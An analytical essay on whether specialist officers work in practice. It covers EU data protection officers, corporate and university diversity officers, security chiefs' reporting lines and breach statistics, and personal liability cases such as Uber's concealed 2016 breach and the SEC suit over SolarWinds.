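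A data protection officer has no veto. The organization remains responsible for complying with the law and can reject her advice. The risk chief at Wells Fargo similarly had access to the board but no authority over the branches. But the law makes it harder to punish a data protection officer for persisting.

The rule on conflicts of interest also limits how much power a data protection officer can have. In April 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. In those roles, the officer made decisions about personal data that a data protection officer is supposed to check independently. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a conflict may exist if an officer's other position involves deciding why and how the organization uses personal data, and that national courts must judge each case on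 its facts. The case concerned an officer at the chipmaker X-FAB Dresden who also chaired the works council. Germany's Federal Labor Court then upheld the officer's removal.

A senior executive who decides what data a product collects cannot also be the company's data protection officer. Large companies can appoint both a chief privacy officer, who shapes products, and a data protection officer, who checks the results. A smaller organization may have to choose between an officer who influences decisions and one who can criticize them freely.

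### How the protections work in practice

National regulators examined how these rules were working in a joint survey in 2023. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the regulators together, published the results in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Twenty-five authorities contacted 61,962 organizations and officers, and 17,490 (28 percent) replied. Organizations sent 15,108 of the replies and officers only 2,382.

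Privacy officers had the worst resources in the public sector, where the law nearly always requires an officer. In surveys that covered public bodies, an average of 66 percent of respondents called resources sufficient, compared with 91 percent in surveys that covered private companies. Among officers at public bodies, 27 percent had a budget, compared with 57 percent at private companies. In the median country, fewer than half of the officers worked full time in the role.

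Some officers also lacked full independence. In the median country, 14 percent of respondents said the officer received instructions on how to carry out her tasks, which the law forbids. In eight countries, more than 20 percent said so. On average, 17 percent expected no reporting to top management, and the most common arrangement was a report once or twice a year. About a third said officers drafted or carried out the privacy risk assessments they are supposed to advise on independently.

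At most 4.35 percent of respondents in any country reported that an officer had been dismissed or otherwise penalized for doing the job. This may be because the legal protection is working or because officers seldom object strongly enough to provoke anyone, and the figure can't distinguish between the two.

Answers were rosier where organizations replied than where officers did:

| Answer | Organizations | Officers |
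|---|---|---|
| Officer is involved in data protection issues all of the time | 28% | 21% |
| Officer always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
| Organization follows the officer's opinions very well | 61% | 47% |

*Averages of national results, from the EDPB.*

Organizations had reason to describe themselves favorably, since the questions came from the authority that can fine them. Only 12 admitted that they lacked an officer whom the law required, and the EDPB considers it highly unlikely that this is the true number. But most authorities surveyed either organizations or officers, but not both, so part of the gap in the table may reflect differences between countries. The averages also give each authority equal weight, whether it received ten answers or more than ten thousand. This makes them a poor guide to how many European officers have each problem, though they remain a reasonable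 guide to which problems are common.

The officers' own answers are more encouraging than Waldman's account. Nearly half said their organization followed their opinions very well, and another 38 percent said it followed them well. However, the question covers only the opinions they had a chance to give, so it would miss cases where engineers never consulted them about a feature.

The European Union may soon amend the Regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus to reduce what companies spend on complying with digital law (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. Its main points concern the definition of personal data, AI training and website cookies (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The Commission and the lawmakers were still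 working on the changes in late November (Duball 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*), so the package had not yet altered the rules on data protection officers.

### What a test of results would need

The interviews and the survey cover officers' influence, resources and independence. They do not compare breaches, fines or data practices at organizations that have a privacy officer with those at similar organizations that have none. About 14 percent of responses to the European survey came from organizations that had appointed an officer without being legally required to. Comparing these with organizations that chose not to appoint one would introduce selection bias, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

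Researchers could avoid this problem by studying Germany, which in 2019 raised the threshold at which its national law requires a company to appoint a privacy officer from 10 people processing personal data to 20. They could compare companies with 10 to 19 such employees, which lost the obligation, with slightly larger companies that kept it, before and after the change.

The effect would be hard to detect, because many small companies had ignored the rule and others would have kept their officer anyway. Suppose the share of the smaller companies with an officer fell from 40 to 25 percent. If having an officer reduces the number of advertising trackers on a company's website by a fifth, the change in the law would raise the group's average number of trackers by only about 3 percent. Fines would be too rare at companies of this size to measure the effect. Trackers are more promising, because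 researchers can count them automatically on thousands of websites without the companies' help.

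## Diversity officers and assigned responsibility

Most studies of specialist officers compare companies that have one with companies that do not. A company also needs to know whether an officer works better than the alternatives. Research on equal employment can help answer this, because American employers have tried several ways of bringing more women and Black people into management. Some train managers to notice their own biases, some find mentors for isolated employees, and some make a person or committee responsible for the result.

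### Seven programs at 708 workplaces

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, compared seven diversity programs at 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They tracked the race and sex of managers using the annual workforce reports that larger employers had to file with the federal government. They then interviewed a human resources manager at each workplace about which programs it had used and when each began.

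They measured the odds that a manager belonged to a particular group, meaning the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it. They compared each workplace with itself over time and adjusted for nationwide trends and for changes in its size, labor supply, lawsuits and other personnel policies. The table gives the average change in the odds over all the years a program was in place.

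| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9%* | +1% | +4%* |
| Diversity committee or task force | +19%* | +27%* | +12%* |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11%* | +13%* | +14%* |
| Diversity training for managers | 0% | −6%* | +3% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6%* | −3% | −8%* |
| Networking groups | +8%* | +1% | −9%* |
| Mentoring | 0% | +24%* | +4% |

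*Calculated from the estimates of Kalev and colleagues. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.*

Kalev and colleagues call affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff responsibility structures, because each gives somebody the job of making progress. An affirmative action plan qualifies because the employer reviews its workforce every year, sets goals and a timetable, and is supposed to put a staff member in charge. Only committees and full-time staff were followed by significant gains for all three groups. Training did little or nothing, but 39 percent of the workplaces used it by 2002, while 19 percent had a committee and 11 percent had full-time staff.

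The gains were small in absolute terms. Full-time staff raised Black men's share of management from 2.1 to 2.4 percent, or from 21 to 24 of every 1,000 managers. "Management" here covers every job above first-line supervisor, and the federal reports do not show whether anyone reached the executive ranks.

### What a responsible person adds

Kalev and colleagues propose an explanation that draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that an organization pursues a specialized goal by appointing specialists and giving them authority. When diversity is everyone's job, each manager puts a production quota or a budget first. A person or committee assigned the job can set a goal, check progress against it and ask managers to explain themselves. If women make up 30 percent of the qualified accountants in a city but 10 percent of a firm's accounting managers, a diversity officer can ask the head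 of accounting why the last five promotions went to men. A trainer who visits for a day can't monitor later promotions.

The goals seem to matter even when employers miss them. Kalev and colleagues cite the economist Jonathan Leonard's study of 3,091 federal contractors, in which employers that set higher goals changed more, although almost none reached their goals.

The other four programs also tended to work better where someone was responsible. Kalev and colleagues tested this for each program and group, twelve combinations in all. Ten of the differences favored workplaces with a responsibility structure, and four of those were statistically significant:

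| Program and group | Nobody responsible | Somebody responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Training, white women | −6% | +7% |
| Rating managers, white women | −4% | +10% |
| Networking, Black men | −16% | −5% |
| Mentoring, Black women | −4% | +35% |

*Change in odds that followed the program, calculated from the estimates of Kalev and colleagues.*

Rating managers on diversity seems to have had little effect unless somebody was there to follow up on the ratings. This result is also relevant to ethics programs, because appraisal is supposed to be one of the ways they influence ordinary decisions. Having a responsible person did not make every diversity program work, however. Networking programs were followed by losses for Black men whether or not a firm had such a person.

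Federal contractors were a further test, because the government required them to write affirmative action plans and put someone in charge. Winning a contract did not by itself increase diversity in management. But after diversity training, white women's odds of being managers rose 11 percent at contractors and fell 9 percent elsewhere. Full-time diversity staff did less for Black managers at contractors, where Black men's odds rose 10 percent, compared with 27 percent at other employers. This may be because most contractors already had someone responsible for diversity.

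Outside enforcement also had its own effects. About a third of contractors went through a federal compliance review, after which the odds rose 8 percent for both white women and Black men. After a discrimination lawsuit, the odds rose 15 percent for white women and by less for the other two groups.

### How far to trust the comparison

If a new chief executive appoints a diversity officer and also promotes more women directly, comparing the workplace before and after cannot separate the two effects. Kalev and colleagues checked whether the makeup of management had begun to change two or three years before a program started, and generally found that it had not. They also got similar results when they left out workplaces that never adopted the program. Neither check rules out the effect of a change of leadership in the year the program started.

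The weak results for training are some evidence against this objection. A committed chief executive would probably pay for training too, so if commitment explained everything, training should look effective. This reasoning fails if indifferent employers buy training mainly to protect themselves in court, and Kalev and colleagues say that employers do use these programs as a legal defense.

The estimates for full-time staff also depend on roughly 80 workplaces. The researchers never observed what those staff did, so the explanation about goals and questions is an inference from which programs worked. They did adjust for recruitment drives and other policies that diversity staff often introduce, which lends the explanation some support because the staff apparently achieved something beyond those policies.

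Committees did at least as well for women as full-time staff did, and Kalev and colleagues note that committees need no extra employees. They suggest that a committee works by making people from several departments responsible for the goal. That would guard against the attitude of the engineers who told Waldman that other people do privacy, because a department head who sits on the committee cannot easily think the goal is someone else's job. On this evidence, a company does not necessarily need a senior officer to make somebody responsible.

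### Chief diversity officers at universities

Bradley, Garven and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Chief Diversity Officers on Diverse Faculty Hiring*, found no benefit from a senior officer. They studied 462 American universities with at least 4,000 students from 2001 to 2016, and searched websites, press releases and organization charts for each university's first chief diversity officer at the level of vice president or above. The share of universities with such an officer, excluding historically Black universities, rose from 5 to 68 percent.

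Bradley and colleagues measured the share of new hires who were Black, Hispanic, Native American or Pacific Islander. They compared each university's share before and after it created a diversity officer post, adjusting for yearly trends and for recent changes in its students and staff. The share did not rise significantly among temporary faculty, tenure-track faculty, tenured faculty or administrators. Universities with an officer also did no better than others at competing for the candidates available in a given year.

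Several estimates for newly hired tenured professors were negative. Excluding historically Black universities, the share from these groups was 2.8 percentage points lower with an officer in place, significant only at the 10 percent level. When Bradley and colleagues used an instrumental variable, the gap grew to 5.6 points and was significant at the 5 percent level, and a broader index of racial and ethnic diversity was also lower. But their instrument was the share of other leading research universities that had an officer, which is nearly the same for every university in a given year. These results are weak evidence that officers did harm, because the instrument cannot easily separate the officers' effect from anything else that changed over the period.

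The study could also have missed a modest benefit. About 11.6 percent of tenure-track hires in 2016 came from these groups. An officer who raised their odds by 14 percent, as diversity staff did for Black men in companies, would raise that share to about 13 percent. The estimate for tenured hires made without the instrument has a standard error of about 1.5 points, judging from its reported significance, so the study would almost certainly have missed a gain of 1.4 points. The estimates for other kinds of hire may be more precise.

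### Why companies and universities differ

Kalev and colleagues compared workplaces where somebody was responsible for diversity with workplaces where nobody was. Universities already had equal opportunity and diversity offices at lower levels, so Bradley and colleagues mostly measured what a vice president adds to them. Both findings could be right if making someone responsible helps but giving that person a higher rank adds little.

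Control over the decision is probably just as important. Academic departments choose their own professors, and Bradley and colleagues suggest that an officer in the president's cabinet may have very little influence over them. Bradley and colleagues also found that when underrepresented groups' share of the existing faculty rose by one percentage point, their share of later tenure-track hires rose by about 1.1 points. This suggests that the makeup of the department matters more than that of the cabinet, although a university trying harder to diversify its faculty would see both figures rise.

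Few candidates from underrepresented groups were available in some fields. These groups earned 14.1 percent of the doctorates awarded to American citizens and permanent residents in 2016, but only 7.9 percent in the physical and earth sciences. The shortage limits how many of these candidates universities can hire in total, but it does not explain why universities with a diversity officer failed to hire a larger share of those available.

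The studies also measured different outcomes. Bradley and colleagues did not count white women, who gained from more of the corporate programs than any other group. They also looked only at new hires, whereas Kalev and colleagues counted everyone in management, so only the corporate results would reflect an officer's success in persuading people to stay. Time is a less convincing explanation. The makeup of a faculty changes slowly because professors stay for decades, but an officer with any influence over hiring should affect new hires within a few years.

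Bradley and colleagues raise the possibility that universities appoint diversity officers to appease critics, in which case some may never have expected hiring to change. They found that universities tended to create the post after student applications had grown unusually slowly, but they could not distinguish universities that wanted to appease critics from those that meant to change their hiring.

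### When the pressure reversed

Corporate diversity posts multiplied after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, when many companies promised to do more about racial inequality. HR Dive reports counts from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs for companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the American stock market. These companies had roughly 6,000 diversity staff at the start of 2017, just over 13,000 at the peak in July 2022 and just under 11,000 in August 2025. The 2025 figure is about 15 percent below the peak but still far above the 2017 level.

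Diversity posts were insecure before federal policy turned against them. Fortune (2023) reported that at more than 600 companies making layoffs, turnover was 33 percent in diversity roles and 21 percent in others. Companies then mostly stopped making new appointments, as with sustainability officers, and hiring fell much further than headcount. Employers advertised about 10,000 diversity jobs in 2022 and about 1,500 in 2025, roughly half the 2019 level, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

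Although total diversity staff had been falling since 2022, Spencer Stuart's *Fortune 500 C-Suite Snapshot 2024* (2025) counted 321 diversity chiefs in June 2024, 9 percent more than a year earlier. The search firm's next edition, *S&P 500 C-Suite Snapshot 2025* (2025), covers what it calls the nine most common functional roles, and diversity chief is not among them. The least common of the nine is chief operating officer, at 284, so the number of diversity chiefs may have fallen below that. But the firm had switched from the Fortune 500 to the S&P 500, and it may have dropped the role for other reasons.

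In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1965 executive order that required federal contractors to have affirmative action plans, and his administration made ending corporate diversity programs a priority. According to Carrier Management (2026), supporters say these programs widen opportunity and improve decisions, while critics, including Trump, say they discriminate against white people and men and undermine merit. Companies that had feared being sued for doing too little about diversity now also feared being sued over their diversity programs.

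Companies dropped written diversity policies faster than they cut diversity jobs. Carrier Management reports that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing diversity criteria for choosing directors fell from 48 percent in 2024 to 12 percent in 2026. A company can quickly delete a sentence from its governance guidelines, but to cut a post it has to dismiss or move someone. Some companies may still use criteria they no longer disclose.

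Job titles have the same weakness as a measure. More than half of the Fortune 100 changed their public language about diversity after the 2024 election, according to HR Brew's *More than half of the Fortune 100 has changed public-facing DEI language* (2026). Revelio Labs' *The Rise and Fall of DEI in Corporate America* (2025) found that 38 percent of the people who left diversity roles moved to a different function at the same company, 55 percent took other kinds of work at a new employer, and 7 percent stayed in the field. Some of the 38 percent may be doing much the same work under a different title.

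When the Reagan administration cut back enforcement of equal employment law in the early 1980s, company specialists kept their programs going by presenting them as diversity management, as Kelly and Dobbin describe in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*. The specialists could give a new business reason for their work because the government had only stopped pressing for it. In 2025 the government was pressing companies to end such work, so a new name offers less protection. Diversity posts have so far survived for some years after losing outside support, but companies have been reluctant to renew them in the face of outside opposition.

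It is unclear whether the cuts changed who gets hired and promoted. Revelio Labs says that companies with diversity teams hire a higher share of Asian, Black and Hispanic employees, and calls this a clear effect. But companies that choose to have these teams may differ from others in ways that explain the gap. The study by Kalev and colleagues doesn't answer the question either, because employers in its sample rarely ended a program.

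The recent cuts would allow a better test, by comparing companies that dropped their diversity staff with similar companies that kept them, but the data are becoming scarcer. The number of Russell 1000 companies disclosing hiring rates by gender fell from 267 in 2025 to 215 in 2026, according to As You Sow's *Workplace Equity Report*. In July 2026 the federal civil rights agency voted to scrap its 60-year-old rule on workforce diversity reporting, according to a headline on Fortune's *diversity and inclusion* page. Kalev and colleagues used the agency's annual workforce reports to measure who became a manager.

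## Security chiefs, reporting lines and data breaches

A chief information security officer (CISO) usually reports to the chief information officer (CIO), who builds and runs the company's computer systems and whose decisions the CISO most needs to question. Security professionals commonly advise companies to have the CISO report to someone else, because they assume this will lead to fewer or less serious break-ins.

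### Why the two executives disagree

Suppose a retailer plans to open a new online checkout on November 1, in time for the holidays, and the CIO will get a bonus if it opens on schedule. In late October the CISO finds a flaw that could let thieves copy customers' card numbers and that will take three weeks to fix. If the CIO delays the opening, he loses his bonus, and nobody can show that the delay prevented a theft. If the CISO reports to him, he can go ahead without the chief executive hearing about the flaw. If she reports to the chief executive instead, the chief executive will at least hear both sides, but may be just as eager to open before the holidays.

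Practitioners describe the same conflict in CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026). Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor, compares it to putting a fire marshal under a manager who earns more by installing fewer sprinklers. Zach Lewis, a university CISO, says a CIO wants systems to stay available, while a CISO has to take them down to repair them. Karanja and Rosso (2017) note in *The Chief Information Security Officer* that a CISO may also keep quiet about flaws that make her boss look bad.

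But the CIO's staff often have to make the repairs, so the CISO needs their cooperation whoever her boss is. Flavio Villanustre, the CISO at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, warns that moving the post under the general counsel or finance chief could weaken that cooperation. IT departments also have large budgets and experienced project managers, which a legal department may lack, according to *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) by IANS, a firm that advises security chiefs. IANS adds that a CISO whom colleagues see as part of IT may struggle with problems outside it, such as employees who give away secrets.

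Reporting to a more senior executive does not guarantee influence either. The risk chief at Wells Fargo reported to the chief executive but depended on the head of the branches for information. A CISO in his position might learn about the new checkout only after it opened.

### Who security chiefs report to

IANS and Artico Search, a recruitment firm, surveyed 662 CISOs in the United States and Canada between April and November 2025. Sixty-four percent answered to IT leaders and 36 percent to business leaders (Hildreth 2026, *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*). CSO Online reports that 11 percent answered to the chief executive, and 5 percent each to the finance chief, the chief risk officer and the general counsel.

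Other surveys give different pictures:

| Survey | Report to IT leaders | Report to the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA and RSA Conference, published 2016 | 63% (CIO only) | 14% |
| IANS and Artico Search, 2025 | 64% | 11% |
| EMA, figures for 2025 | 30% | 42% |

*The 2016 figures come from Bushell-Embling (2016), in *Only 1 in 7 security chiefs report to the CEO*.*

If the first two surveys are right, a decade of advice has done little to change whom CISOs report to. The surveys are not strictly comparable, because the 2016 one was worldwide and counted only CIOs, while IANS also counted technology chiefs. But EMA, an industry analyst firm, reports that the share of CISOs under IT leaders fell from 54 to 30 percent in two years. It also reports that 62 percent had "board-level reporting," so its categories must overlap. Some CISOs who only occasionally brief the chief executive may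 have been counted as reporting to the chief executive.

None of these organizations is fully independent, since IANS sells advice to CISOs and Artico recruits them. Company filings are a useful check because they do not depend on who chooses to answer a survey. Since 2023 the SEC has required public companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity. CSO Online's *Cybersecurity trends in SEC filings* (2026) examined the reports of 200 of the largest American companies and found that CISOs still reported most often to the CIO, with no clear second. More than 50 of the reports did not make the reporting line clear. The writer used AI models to extract the answers, and a later check changed 10 to 30 percent of the entries, depending on the question.

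Higher-ranking CISOs are more likely to report outside IT. In large organizations, 44 percent of CISOs with executive titles did so, according to Hunt Scanlon's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*. That is a higher share than among CISOs in general. If companies with these CISOs had fewer breaches, it would be hard to tell whether the reason was the reporting line, the CISO's rank, or the company's greater concern about security.

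### Technology executives in top management

Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang (2013), in *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, found fewer breaches between 2003 and 2008 at companies with a technology executive in the top management team. Karanja and Rosso cite this as one reason to expect new CISO posts to report to the chief executive. But the 2013 paper is not a study of reporting lines, and its technology executives included CIOs.

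Kwon's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Information Risk Management in Electronic Markets* (2010), details what seems to be an earlier version of the analysis. Kwon searched news reports and found 232 breaches at S&P 1500 companies. Kwon counted a company as having a technology executive at the top if one appeared in a database of pay for each company's top five to nine executives. Of the 1,462 companies in the sample, 283 had one.

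The odds of a reported breach were about 31 percent lower in the year after a company had a technology executive at the top, with a margin of error from 55 percent lower to 5 percent higher. Kwon also found that the odds of outside auditors finding weaknesses in a company's IT controls were about 52 percent lower. This result was statistically stronger, and it does not depend on whether the company was attacked or noticed an attack. However, the auditors were examining controls over financial reporting, which are only part of a company's defenses against data theft.

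Neither result is a reason to stop having the CISO report to the CIO. If the executive at the top was a CIO, the companies with fewer breaches may have been ones where the CISO had a powerful boss in IT. The comparison adjusted for profitability and the industry's use of IT, but not for company size. A breach at a national retailer is more likely to make the news than one at a small manufacturer. If technology executives were less often among the best paid at very large companies, size could explain part of the gap.

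The findings on pay look less reliable. Kwon and colleagues report fewer breaches where technology executives had higher salaries, and where their bonuses and stock compared well with those of other executives. But the thesis implies an impossibly large effect for bonuses and stock. It expresses the comparison as a fraction of the technology executive's own bonuses and stock, and an improvement of just one-tenth in that fraction would cut the odds of a breach by more than 99 percent. Estimates this large often result from fitting a statistical model too closely to a small sample. The results on turnover also changed between versions. In the thesis, companies with higher turnover among technology executives had significantly more breaches, but Kwon reported no significant link in a seminar abstract.

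Other studies of technology executives have mixed findings. *The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches* found that companies that publicly disclosed having a CIO were more likely to suffer a breach, although there were fewer breaches where the CIO had a technology background or longer experience in the job. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* studied breaches from 2005 to 2017 and found fewer where the chief executive had IT expertise. It argues that no executive can control the risk alone. A chief executive who understands a security flaw in a new checkout system may well delay its launch, regardless of who reports the flaw.

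### Hiring a security chief after a break-in

Target hired its first CISO after thieves stole the details of more than 40 million of its customers' payment cards. Neiman Marcus did the same after a theft of 350,000 cards. This was a common response. Karanja (2017), in *The role of the chief information security officer*, examined American companies that suffered breaches between 2009 and 2015 and found that a number of them reorganized their security and hired a CISO afterward.

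A competitor's breach can have a similar effect. In *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, a Temple University dissertation, Gao (2023) followed 1,592 American companies from 2008 to 2020 and looked for security executives at the level of vice president or above. Companies had such an executive in 8 percent of the quarterly observations. The estimates imply that a company was 3.4 percentage points more likely to have one if one in ten of its competitors had a breach that quarter. Companies were also somewhat more likely to have a security executive when their competitors had one, though the evidence for this was weaker.

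CISOs seem more likely to report to the chief executive when their post is new. Karanja and Rosso collected 55 CISO hires that companies announced in press releases between 2010 and 2014. Among those who reported to either the chief executive or the CIO, 20 of 26 in new posts reported to the chief executive, compared with 6 of 16 replacements. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times.

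Karanja and Rosso suggest that it is politically easier to give a new post a high position than to take an existing one away from the CIO. Chief executives may also take a close interest after a scandal, then hand oversight of the post to the CIO once the alarm has passed. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they compare different companies instead of following the same post over time. These CISOs are also not typical, since companies tend to announce their most senior hires. Almost half reported to the chief executive, compared with 14 percent in the 2016 survey.

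Gao also found that companies filed about 8 percent more successful patent applications when they had a CISO in top management. *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams* (2025), the published version, suggests that a CISO can make it safer to adopt new technology and can protect the company's inventions from theft. But a company might also hire a CISO because it is already expanding its research.

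Another part of the dissertation does compare reporting lines. Companies that paid more attention to security tended to have lower operating income, but the difference was smaller where the CISO reported outside IT. Shareholders may find that useful, but operating income doesn't measure how well a company is protected against breaches.

Executives' pay may also affect how soon companies disclose data breaches. Gao found that among breached companies, those with better-paid technology and security executives told the SEC sooner, while those with better-paid executives in other roles told it later. When the board included directors who had experienced breaches at other companies, the link between technology executives' pay and faster disclosure was weaker, and the link between other executives' pay and delay was stronger.

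### Why breach counts mislead

A company can record a breach only if it notices one. A good CISO should prevent some break-ins and also install better monitoring, which reveals more of those that still happen. Suppose a new CISO reduces the true number of breaches from 10 a year to 8, while the share that the company detects rises from 50 to 75 percent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True breaches | 10 | 8 |
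| Share detected | 50% | 75% |
| Recorded breaches | 5 | 6 |
| Undetected breaches | 5 | 2 |

The company is safer, but its recorded breaches have risen by 20 percent. Undetected breaches have fallen by more than half, but outsiders can't see that. With the same fall in actual breaches, recorded breaches will rise whenever the new detection rate is above 62.5 percent. A careless CISO could have few recorded breaches simply by removing the monitoring software.

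This problem matters less for breaches that outsiders discover, such as when a bank traces fraudulent purchases to one store. It could also mean that Kwon's estimate is too small. If technology executives improved detection, news reports would have included some breaches that would previously have gone unnoticed, offsetting some of the breaches the executives prevented.

A CISO hired after a breach looks more effective than she is, as does any officer hired after an unusually bad year. Kwon's figures work out to about one reported breach per company every 38 years, so even a company at higher risk than most would probably report no breach the next year, with or without a new CISO. Comparisons between companies make CISOs look less effective than they are, because companies that have already been breached are more likely to have one.

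Attackers also choose their targets. A bank with millions of customers has more reason than a gravel company to hire an experienced CISO, and attackers have more reason to target it. If she makes the bank too hard to breach, they may move on to a competitor. In a study comparing the two banks, her estimated effect would then include both the attacks she prevented and the extra ones at the competitor, even though the total number of victims might be the same.

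Public records of breaches depend on what companies have to disclose. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had reported incidents to the SEC since April 2024. Fifteen used the mandatory section, which covers incidents with a material effect on the business, and 26 used a voluntary one. The SEC had told companies in May 2024 to keep the mandatory section for material incidents. A researcher who counted only mandatory reports could therefore mistake a change in which section companies use for an improvement in security. Security chiefs may also have personal reasons to favor or resist disclosure, since the authorities have taken legal action against some of them as individuals.

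### Whether to move the post

People who recommend taking the CISO out of IT mostly cite the conflict of interest. *Improving Information Security Through Organizational Change*, an article from the professional association ISACA, argues that CISOs must report to the highest level to be heard and taken seriously. The software vendor Cyber Sierra gives figures in *Why Your CISO Shouldn't Report to Your CIO*: about 40 percent of people whose security teams reported to a CISO were confident that they could detect and respond to threats, against 31 percent of those whose teams reported to a CIO. But this compares teams under a CISO with teams under a CIO, and does not show whom the CISO should report to. Confidence is also a poor measure of security, because a team that never looks for intruders may feel safe.

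Prince (2010), in *Data Breaches Less Costly with Strong CISO*, describes Ponemon Institute research in five countries, in which breaches cost 21 percent less per stolen record where a CISO led the response. Companies with a CISO may have been better prepared in other ways. Larger breaches can also cost less per record because investigation and legal fees are spread over more records. The finding also doesn't show whether reporting lines matter, since a CISO can lead the response while reporting to the CIO.

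The advice therefore rests mainly on plausible reasoning. The conflict of interest is real, and research found that banks whose risk officers reported to the board did better in the financial crisis, which gives the reasoning some indirect support. But a bank's risk officer mainly limits what traders do, while a CISO needs the IT department to carry out repairs, so separating her from that department may do more harm. A company could reduce the conflict without moving the post by letting the CISO take a disputed launch directly to the chief executive and by excluding repairs from the calculation of the CIO's bonus.

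Researchers could learn more by measuring something closer to the conflict than breaches. Bhatt and Karanja (2015), in *Who Should the Chief Information Security Officer Be Reporting To?*, proposed comparing financial results and business downtime. Downtime is an awkward measure because a CISO who insists on repairs will cause some of it. A better measure would be how long a company takes to install an urgent software repair after its release. Outsiders can often check this on systems connected to the internet.

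Researchers could compare how that delay changes at companies that move the CISO out of IT and at similar companies that do not. The most informative cases would be companies that moved the post for an unrelated reason, such as a merger that left them temporarily without a CIO. If repairs slowed after the move, Villanustre's concern about cooperation would be a likely explanation.

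## Personal liability of specialist officers

If a court could fine or imprison a security chief after a breach, she can cite the risk to her own career when she refuses to approve a checkout system with a security flaw. A colleague who wants to launch on time may find that harder to dismiss than a warning about customers. But the same threat could lead her to protect herself instead of the customers. She might stop putting flaws in writing, or spend her time collecting signatures that spread the blame. A good candidate with other offers might not take the job.

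Courts and regulators have punished some specialist officers for their own deceit, such as misleading an investigator, and others for company failures they were supposed to prevent. An honest officer can avoid the first kind of liability, but honesty offers less protection against the second, because other people may have made the decisions that caused the failure.

### Why the threat can work in either direction

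Suppose a security chief finds a flaw that has a 10 percent chance of causing a breach if nobody repairs it. The company repairs it 50 percent of the time if she reports it in writing, but only 20 percent of the time if she mentions it to a colleague. After a breach, regulators sue her 40 percent of the time if a document shows that she knew about the flaw, and 10 percent of the time if none does.

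| What she does | Chance of a breach | Chance of a lawsuit against her |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the flaw | 8% | 0.8% |
| Reports it in writing | 5% | 2% |
| Reports it in writing, and regulators count this in her favor | 5% | 0.25% |

A written report makes the company safer but more than doubles her own risk. The last row shows the case where regulators treat the report as evidence that she did her job and sue her after only 5 percent of breaches. Reporting the flaw is then the safest choice for her too. A larger penalty would strengthen her motive in either case, so it could lead to more warnings or fewer, depending on how regulators treat the report.

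### The breach that Uber's security chief concealed

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in publicly available code and used it to download information about tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The FTC began to investigate the company's security. Uber then hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as chief security officer, and he helped the company respond to the investigation. He testified under oath in November 2016. Ten days later he learned that hackers had used the same weakness to take records on about 57 million users and drivers, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

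Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out." Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws. In return, the hackers signed a nondisclosure agreement that Sullivan helped draft, which falsely stated that they had taken no data. He told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement, but hid the breach from the general counsel. When a new chief executive asked about it in 2017, Sullivan again said that the hackers had taken nothing. The new chief executive discovered the truth, fired him and made the breach public.

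In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony (knowing about a serious crime and concealing it). Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. He was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges for mishandling a breach, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023).

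Sullivan argued on appeal that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything, and that the jury might have convicted him merely for staying silent. In *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether such silence would be a crime. Uber had a duty to disclose, and the judges saw no realistic way for jurors to find that Sullivan had deliberately withheld information without also finding that he had made Uber break that duty. An officer can therefore be guilty of obstruction even if only the company has a duty to disclose. The judges also rejected the idea that a later agreement could turn the hack into authorized research.

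The appeals court refused to rehear the case in November 2025. The U.S. Supreme Court denied Sullivan's petition on June 29, 2026 (*Order List*, 2026), so the conviction stands.

Sullivan's crime was deceit, so his case gives an honest security chief little reason to fear prison over a breach. At his sentencing he said that, unlike many security executives, he had a voice within the company and should have used it to fight for transparency. The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* also reports that Orrick called Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive, "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why Kalanick had not been charged. The prosecutor declined to answer.

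### SolarWinds and the officer's own warnings

SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. In December 2020 it announced that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion software, in a cyberattack later called SUNBURST. Its share price had fallen about 35 percent by the end of the month.

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. The SEC (2023) alleged that they had told investors about generic, hypothetical risks while they knew of specific weaknesses. Much of its evidence came from inside the company. An engineer had warned in 2018 that the remote access setup was "not very secure," and Brown said in a presentation that year that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable. The SEC also alleged that Brown had failed to fix the problems or, at times, to raise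 them forcefully enough within the company. It sought financial penalties and an order barring Brown from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

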